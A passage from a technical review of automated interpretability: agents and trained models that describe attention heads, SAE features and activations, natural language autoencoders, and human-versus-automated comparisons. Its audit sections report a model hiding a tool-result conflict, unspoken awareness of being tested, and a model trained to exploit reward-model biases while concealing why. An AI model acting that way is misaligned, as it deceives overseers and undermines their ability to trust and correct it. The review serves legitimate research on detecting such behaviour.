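To see how much the systems relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the indirect-object experiments:

corrupted result = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems, so memory alone can't explain their scores. The steady accuracy before that could mean that Claude was relying on memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. If a head normally gives 0.8 of its attention to the recipient's name, the name still gets at least 0.24 at α = 0.7, while a random token gets 0.56. That is misleading in a single prompt. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, the random token changes while the recipient's name keeps its share, so a model that compares ten prompts could still work out the answer.

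The published answers weren't always right either. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may fit the original study's prompts better, but it is doubtful as a general name.

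They found the same problem in the circuit for objects in boxes, where 40 heads shared the label "value fetcher". Heads with this label should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Across 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 attended most to the correct object on fewer than half of the prompts, and one did so on only 2%. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

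### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no human descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions much the same. An attention head has two separable parts. Its query and key weights (QK) determine which tokens it attends to, and its value and output weights (OV) determine what information it adds. They swapped each part separately and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

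dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, averaged here over 40 prompts.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts together heads that are a small distance apart. For one head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which runs from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A score of 0.2, as when a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, means that heads are only slightly closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

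| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems grouped heads better than chance but usually worse than the human researchers, whose own scores were low. Results varied a lot between runs. The best acronym grouping from each system scored 0.30, well above the published one, but picking the best of many runs inflates the score. Higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published ones, except on Pythia-160M, where there was almost no relation.

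The low scores might be due to the test as much as the groupings. A head's weights suit the inputs of its own layer, so two heads in different layers could do the same job and still not be interchangeable. The test also doesn't use the descriptions, so shuffling the names of the groups wouldn't change the score. The test can help choose between several runs of an agent, but it can't show that a description is true.

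### When an agent is worth using

InterpAgent made 13 model calls per feature, compared with one for a one-shot description. With GPT-4o mini, each feature took about three minutes and cost 0.6 cents, 34 times the cost of a one-shot description. A million features would cost about $6,100 at that price, or about $124,000 with GPT-5.4, the most expensive model in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's estimates. SAGE used about 26,500 tokens per round.

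Given results like these, running an agent on every feature in a large SAE makes little sense. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) suggest a better use in *AnyBottle*, where they build classifiers that rely on a few dozen selected features. They argue that these are few enough for an agent to name and for a person to then check every name. An agent is also worth trying if a decision depends on exactly where a feature stops firing, or if a one-shot description fails on passages that nearly fit. If a fixed set of experiments would answer the question, running them all and asking for one description takes less compute and may be just as good.

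Anyone who uses an agent should read some of its transcripts. An agent may be guessing if it stops after one or two rounds, reports results that no tool returned, or ignores a result that doesn't fit, as GPT-4 did with "train". A stronger check is to run the agent again with fully shuffled results. If its description stays much the same, the experiments had little effect on it.

Memory is harder to detect, since Claude gave almost no sign of it. Researchers can ask the model directly about the component, and can also hide the layer and head numbers, because Claude had memorised them. Artificial units, or components that nobody has written about, are safer for testing an agent than famous circuits.

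An agent optimizing a score improves much more on the test it can see than on others. The larger gain on SAGE's first measure is a mild example. The remedy is to withhold some passages, and preferably a different kind of test, until the agent has finished. Counting the descriptions the agent tried also helps, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than a single score even if the descriptions haven't improved.

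## Training a model to describe activations directly

Researchers can train a language model to take an activation as input and describe what it encodes, instead of studying a unit through the inputs that activate it. Inserting the activation is simple because a prompt reaches the first layer as vectors, and software can replace one of them with an activation from the model being studied.

In 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes used models to describe activations without any training. Both insert an activation into a prompt that asks for an explanation, and the model continues the prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues consider training much more effective. When they gave an untrained copy of a model an activation in place of a word, it wrote nonsense.

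### Asking questions about an activation

Training requires activations paired with correct statements about them. LatentQA, another method from 2024, gets these pairs from conversations in which an instruction determines which statement is correct. For example, if a user has asked for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the reader model learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes.

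*Activation Oracles* (2025) used broader training so that one model could answer arbitrary questions about activations. An oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small set of added weights. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it learns from questions about hidden system prompts, from yes-or-no questions, and from predicting the tokens before or after an activation. The oracles handled questions quite unlike those in training. Li and colleagues used similar supervision in 2025 to train models to explain their own computations, including what their features represent.

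A question can suggest its own answer, and oracles tend to answer whether or not the activation contains useful information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle was given activations from the tokens just before a model answered A or B, and it predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.55, close to chance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. Oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present in an activation, so a negative answer doesn't show that the concept is absent.

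### Describing features from their directions

The same method can describe an SAE feature without any passages that activate it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the feature's decoder direction to a language model's vectors at four positions near the end of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the vectors at those positions, and α is 0.2. The layers up to that point stay frozen, so the direction keeps its meaning. Training adjusts the later layers until the model writes the feature's description.

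The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, and many were unusable. Meng and colleagues read the passages for 200 random features of one SAE and found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate description, so the researchers had a language model select features with a clear pattern and a matching description. This left up to 48,000 training pairs per SAE.

The test used other features from the same SAE. A judge model compared each new description with Neuronpedia's, and the score is the percentage that agreed. These are the results for the best setup, layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B:

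| Features tested | No training | 1,500 pairs | 48,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that met the training standard | 1.6 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 that met a stricter standard | 1.2 | 41.3 | 56.1 |
| 200 low-numbered ones that met the stricter standard | 2.5 | 74.0 | 80.5 |

The model described features it had never seen, so it clearly learned something general. It also did well on another SAE trained at the same layer, with 64.4% and 65.9% agreement on the two larger sets. But agreement on those sets fell to about 25% at layer 53, and a 1-billion-parameter model never reached 20% on them.

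The scores don't show whether this method is better than an example-based pipeline, because the pipeline's own labels are the reference. Copying every label would score 100%, and correcting a wrong one would count as a failure. The judge also counted descriptions as matches if they were broader or narrower than the label, or strongly associated with it. Meng and colleagues give some examples in which the new description looks better. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", though it always activates most strongly on "forever", and the trained model wrote "forever". A detection test of both descriptions on the same features would be a fairer comparison.

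The training inputs and labels are also mismatched. The decoder direction belongs to a feature's output side, but the labels describe when the feature fires, so the model has to guess when it fires based on the decoder direction.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles and SAEVerbalizer both learn from answers that somebody already has, and for most of what an activation encodes, nobody has one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the answer with a round trip. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ(z) of the activation. Both start as copies of the subject model, and training reduces the average squared error

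L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because choosing words is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. In the open versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h. Each description z gets a reward of −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from z, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

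This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and guesses which features of it a language model would be using to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to write that guess from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the guess. Supervised training gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for straying too far from the initial writing style.

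As FVE rose, the descriptions became more useful for recovering known facts about a text, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would do well on all these tasks, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for proving that NLAs reveal anything beyond what the text shows. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, which suggests that the two models weren't relying much on a hidden code in the wording.

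Researchers can also edit a description and check whether the subject model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering worked only about half the time.

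### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker writing in English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

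In another case, a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Tracing the influence of SAE features on the answer supported the same explanation. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers didn't take this as evidence of a plan to deceive.

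The researchers also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested without saying so. For each transcript, they generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of the response, and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of them. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 26% on a standard coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary user conversations.

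The absolute numbers mean little because even rare mistakes in the descriptions can inflate them. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as showing awareness. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the descriptions showed that suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens next to those statements showed no sign of it.

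The comparisons are more convincing. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic usually lowered it and never raised it. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the measure would change in the same way if the state encoded only "this prompt looks artificial". This is a fair objection to calling the state a belief, but it matters less for finding out which evaluations the model can tell apart from real use.

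### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score AI responses. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

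According to Anthropic, agents without the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had been trained on them. In successful runs, the agent typically provoked one of the odd behaviours and found descriptions of it as a known reward model bias.

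This is an improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions of individual biases but not of the idea that connected them. Only an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint described that idea.

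### False statements in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and treating them as a source of hypotheses.

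Deleting a single true claim damaged reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a single false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this difference might be expected to lower it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported content in three open models grew by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. This may overstate the problem, since a correct statement about the model's internal state could also lack support in the text. But many errors were plain, as when one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell for a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell in the text.

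### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The reconstructor needs text that identifies the activation, whether or not the text is true. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the reconstruction at all.

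Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how often this happens in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one specific claim c to a false alternative and computes the drop in reconstruction quality:

Δr = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Overall reconstruction was good (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance), but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference to it. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Masking the content words destroyed the reconstruction while paraphrasing didn't, which suggests that the reconstruction depended mostly on the gist.

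False wording can even help reconstruction. In small artificial models whose activations had known contents, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a wrong word reliably stood for something else. Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where an NLA started from entirely implausible guesses about what the model was thinking. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

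The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length 1, the lowest average error possible after reading a description z is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for helping to restore a noisy copy of the activation, so it can reward ruling out possibilities even when the average stays the same. It reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, with little change in usefulness.

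Better reconstruction doesn't always make a natural language autoencoder (NLA) more useful for audits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed several NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 training steps. Scores on all their tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and about when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving.

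### Checking the claims independently

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because the text is available. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a judge rewarded true claims about the input and penalised false ones, and this made the descriptions more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions mostly became vague.

A second reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's output can expose private codes in claims about the model's internal state. In Dingeto's artificial models, the original reconstructor depended on the coded words in 53–89% of cases and an independent one in only 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect on the independent one. A probe can check a claim without using the description's wording, provided someone has labelled examples of the concept. Interventions are the strongest test, because they check whether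 the description predicts how the subject model will behave. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are hardest where people most want to use NLAs, since nobody can label a production model's hidden motives.

Two tests suggest that the verbalizer does more than rewrite the input text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of a model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word. The descriptions differed according to the word, even though the input text was identical.

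Descriptions seem much less informative about why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Comparison with the example-based loop

An example-based pipeline generates each description only once. After that, finding which named features are active on a token takes little more than one pass through the SAE's encoder. SAEVerbalizer uses less compute per feature than such a pipeline, because it doesn't need to run the subject model on a corpus and writes at most 15 tokens. Describing all 262,144 features of an SAE would take under 4 million output tokens.

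An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs. Oracles need less training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used 288,000 examples for a 27-billion-parameter model, whereas each of Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs, for a much smaller model, generated about a million descriptions during reinforcement learning.

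Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the compute needed to use an NLA, but it suits only information that persists throughout the stretch. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of averaged activations were better at revealing that a model had made something up, as long as the stretch stayed within the invented passage. Secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply, became harder to recover as the stretch grew longer.

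The methods also differ in what they can describe. Unlike an example-based pipeline, SAEVerbalizer could produce a description of a feature that never fires on the corpus, although it was tested only on features with clear examples. An NLA needs no dictionary, so it can express combinations that no single feature represents. But a standard NLA reads only one layer, and at an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 it leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Its text doesn't show what is missing.

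A feature is a fixed part of the SAE, so researchers can look up its name, test it on new text, and steer or remove it in another conversation. An NLA description applies to one token, at one layer, in one run of the model. Even if "the user is Russian" appears in two descriptions, different directions may have produced them. NLAs are therefore better suited to working out what happened in a particular transcript. To monitor for a suspected state later, researchers would still need to find a feature or train a probe that tracks it, and test the feature or probe on text where the state should be absent.

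## Comparing automated descriptions with human analysis

One way to judge an automated description is to compare it with one written by a person who has studied the same unit. Researchers have mostly used the standard scores to decide which of the two is better, so the result depends on whether a good human description gets a high score.

### Early comparisons

For the 2023 project on GPT-2, Bills and colleagues had contractors write and evaluate descriptions of neurons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Atkinson and Feucht note that the simulator had not reached human performance either. A weak simulator can give a good description a low score, so it may have caused some of the poor results.

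The gap seemed to have closed a year later, when EleutherAI compared models' descriptions of 350 features with one person's descriptions of 35 and found them similar. EleutherAI warned that people don't always write descriptions that score well on detection and fuzzing, and that descriptions people find good might need to be measured in other ways.

Choi and colleagues ran the best-documented early comparison. Four experts wrote trial descriptions, and the highest scorer, who was also an author of the study, then described 100 neurons. This annotator saw the same strongest examples as the explainer and could test descriptions on the simulator and revise them. The annotator spent six hours in total, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and made about three attempts at each. The team then scored the best human and best automated description of each neuron on new passages. The automated descriptions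 averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The explainer had two advantages. It made 25 attempts per neuron, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like its own. Using an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator removed only the second advantage. The averages were then 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated description won on 65 neurons.

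A difference of this size can come from wording alone. For a neuron that responds to text about reinforcement learning, both descriptions named that subject and added some example terms, but the automated one scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74. The annotator also did much the same quick job as the explainer, reading examples that strongly activated the neuron and trying to raise a score. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a person could find with more time and tools.

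### Nineteen faulty descriptions out of fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne looked more closely, in a project for SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research. They took the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, obtained a description of each from Delphi, the standard one-shot pipeline, and compared it with a human description. They required a description to

- cover most of the feature's activations,
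- take no more than one or two brief sentences,
- hold up on edge cases and weaker activations,
- have clear boundaries, and
- mention any clear effect on the model's output.

Nineteen of the 50 descriptions (38%) failed at least one requirement. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call a lack of sensitivity. Another seven described the text that activates a feature without mentioning that the feature is mainly about what the model will write next. Two were false, including one that gave "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". The last three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges. Parkhamchuk and Payne described that feature in 14 words, as responding to times and dates in formal announcements of events.

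With 50 features, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The number of failures depends on the requirements, which Parkhamchuk and Payne chose. Someone who only wanted to know when a feature fires, and didn't mind long descriptions, might count as few as nine.

They then built an agent to address these faults, with tools to write test sentences, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer the model and save notes. They compared its descriptions with those from Delphi and from interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The researchers wrote their descriptions to meet the five requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and also did the scoring. The table gives average scores on 27 features, in per cent.

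| Description by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent did no better than Delphi, although it cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. The experts did far worse than both, with detection and fuzzing scores not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

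### The "so far" feature

One of the 27 features fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's description was just that phrase, and it scored 97.5% on detection. The experts found more, writing that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Their description scored 59%.

The experts' description can't be much worse than the automated one. Any passage that contains "so far" fits both. The experts' description also fits passages with "thus far" or "to date", but few random passages contain either phrase. A reader who applied both descriptions literally to the same passages would therefore give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score.

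A score of 59% means that the scorer did something else. If half the passages activated the feature, it got 41% of its answers wrong, for instance by rejecting all the non-activating passages and accepting only 18% of the activating ones. Yet most of the activating passages must have contained "so far", or Delphi's description would not have scored 97.5%. The wording may have confused the scorer, which judges whole passages in the detection test, while the experts' description specifies single words inside phrases. Rewriting that description as "the phrases *so far*, *thus far* and *to date*" and scoring it again would help check this.

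The experts' description of another feature scored lower for a different reason. They wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. Their description scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. To use the experts' description, the scorer would have to work out what the subject model predicts next at each point in a passage. EleutherAI had already found this problem with a feature that promotes gendered pronouns, and argued that such descriptions need to be tested with interventions.

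### Worse experts or a poor scorer

There are two ways to read the low human scores. Either the experts' descriptions were worse, or the scorer penalised them for accurate qualifications.

Some evidence supports the first reading. More than 98% of a feature's activations are below its top range, and these weaker activations look much noisier. The experts tried to account for them and may have described some of the noise. If the test passages covered all levels of activation, as Delphi's usually do, a description that was right about the weaker activations should have scored higher as a result. One expert description, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A scorer that was guessing would get about 50%, so this description may have pointed to something more common in the non-activating passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description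 was accurate in manual tests. But the claim that the experts' descriptions were better is based largely on such tests and on requirements that the experts had set out to meet.

The second reading has more support. The "so far" result is very hard to explain any other way. The experts also came within two points of Delphi on embedding similarity, so they had probably identified the right subjects. They lost points only where a model had to apply their descriptions as rules. Stating exactly what a concept includes and excludes seldom raises the score when the non-activating passages are random, but the extra words can still cause the scorer to make mistakes.

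The experts also did badly on the easiest features. On five features with at least half of their total activation on a single token, they averaged 70.0%, compared with 89.5% for Delphi. On the five most diffuse features, they averaged 59.5% and Delphi 76.2%. The gap was slightly larger on the single-token features, where one would expect it to be smallest if the experts had simply failed to see the patterns. However, five features per group is a very small sample.

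A test that uses no descriptions suggests that people are at least as good as models at recognising the patterns. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people and models looked at five passages, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the fifth. The people, all authors on the paper, were right 65% of the time over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing, and mostly did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This makes it less likely that the experts missed patterns that Delphi found, although recognising a pattern is different from describing it well.

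A more direct test would be to give both descriptions to people who had seen neither and ask them to predict when the feature fires. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) shows that this is practical. Five medical experts read automated descriptions of 30 neurons and rated how likely each neuron was to fire on a passage. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the real activations and classified 27 of 30 passages correctly. All 30 neurons came from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result shows that people can use high-scoring descriptions, but low-scoring ones were not tested.

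Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features limit the scores. Splitting, absorption and polysemanticity leave many features without a clean one-sentence description, and the best score from any method fell from 91.6% on single-token features to 76.7% on diffuse ones. They rightly call this weak evidence, since the experts scored well below the supposed ceiling. The agent and Delphi may have scored similarly because both systems' descriptions were written to suit the same scorer. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's prompt, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. The agent rarely used steering, which didn't raise its scores, and on one feature it tried 45 rewordings seeking a 2% gain. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both systems, so neither had reached the ceiling.

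### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues gathered better evidence on whether the features or the descriptions are at fault. Their tool, DECODE, shows an expert 20 passages that activate a feature, descriptions of the feature by three models, and three scores for each description. The expert first decides whether two similar features split a concept arbitrarily, then whether the descriptions of a feature are right and, if not, what went wrong. The descriptions may have missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or in the context, such as a topic, or the feature may have no coherent pattern.

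Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability each diagnosed all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with these results in per cent:

| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3 | 46.2 | 44.7 |
| No coherent pattern | 43.5 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| Descriptions missed the wording | 0.4 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Descriptions missed the context | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
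| Arbitrary split | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

By these figures, the SAE caused 84–90% of the failures, which better descriptions would not have prevented. In one arbitrary split, a feature fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. The individual descriptions were accurate, and the expert found the fault only by comparing the two features.

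In about two hours, each expert gave a final diagnosis by hand to only 85 to 106 of the 16,384 features, and a classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. One of the authors decided the reference labels after reading suggestions from Claude Opus 4.8, so they are also a matter of opinion and may be wrong.

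The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five diagnoses, which gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. The experts' labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29, so the classifier's diagnosis of any single feature is unreliable. The overall pattern is better supported, because the experts also attributed 80–89% of the failures they labelled by hand to the SAE. However, the features they labelled were not a random sample, because the tool selected typical cases and then difficult ones.

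"No coherent pattern" may also be too broad a category. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features defined by their outputs might need their own categories. Seven of the 50 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne checked seemed to be mainly about the output. The same proportion here would be about 2,300 features, and an expert who saw only activating passages might well have found no pattern in some of them.

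The study also tested a rule that used the scores and other statistics in place of human judgement. The rule correctly identified only 10% of the features with no coherent pattern in the reference set, and passed 58% as well explained. The experts' sessions identified 67–87% of them. The rule found more of the well-explained features, 84% compared with 55–75% for the experts. Its cutoff was an average score of 0.35, which is lenient because guessing gives about 0.5 on each test. Kim and colleagues had chosen it as a first filter before human inspection. A stricter cutoff would presumably pass fewer incoherent features but also reject more well-explained ones.

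### Disagreement and anchoring

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If they agree on 75% of features and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.5. For pairs of Kim and colleagues' experts, κ was between 0.48 and 0.66. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from those with no coherent pattern. More than one expert made a final diagnosis by hand for only 33 features, so these figures are probably rough.

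People seem to agree more when a question has a definite answer. In the test with five passages, two people's accuracy scores correlated at 0.87 over 40 features. Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69, so on this task a model can agree with a person almost as well as two people agree with each other.

Seeing the models' descriptions first can also influence an expert. One of the three experts in Kim and colleagues' study read a summary of the descriptions before looking at the passages. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and decided that the descriptions were wrong. On a closer look, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own idea from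 the passages first and did not have this problem.

Anchoring on the model's description made one reviewer here too literal and too strict, but it might also lead reviewers to accept whatever the model wrote. Three people are too few to show which effect is more common. An easy way to prevent both is to hide the descriptions until the reviewer has written down a guess.

### Dividing the work

Models should write the first description of every unit and run the tests. Average scores are good enough for many comparisons between methods. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had crowd workers evaluate five ways of describing vision neurons, and the workers' judgements ranked the methods in nearly the same order as an automated score. The test with five passages may be a useful extra screen for incoherent features, because the passage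 that doesn't belong comes from text that activates other features rather than from random text.

People should check a random sample of the catalogue, including high-scoring descriptions, because features with no coherent pattern can still score well. A sample of 100 gives the share of faulty descriptions to within about 10 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' reference set took about two minutes per feature, so checking the sample would take one person three or four hours, not counting new experiments. If a decision depends on a particular feature, someone should run experiments on it and compare it with the most similar features.

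For this kind of expert review, covering more features seems more useful than having several people read each one. When Kim and colleagues combined all three experts' labels, macro-F1 rose from around 0.4 for each expert's session to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's labels with ones made by hand, which corrected a net 158 labels, compared with a net nine for majority voting. The combined result was also no better than the 0.60–0.65 that each expert's own labels had scored.

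It is therefore sensible to have one reviewer assess most of the sample and a second assess perhaps a third of it, to measure how often they agree. A third reviewer can settle their disagreements. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend sending only doubtful cases to additional experts, and keeping a shared list of decided examples so that everyone applies the same standard.

Crowd workers who judge whether a concept is present in single images or passages need a different rule. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13%, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in a share β of the images, and each rater independently makes a mistake with probability η. If k raters all say that it is present, the probability that they are right is

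P = (1 − η)ᵏβ / [(1 − η)ᵏβ + ηᵏ(1 − β)]

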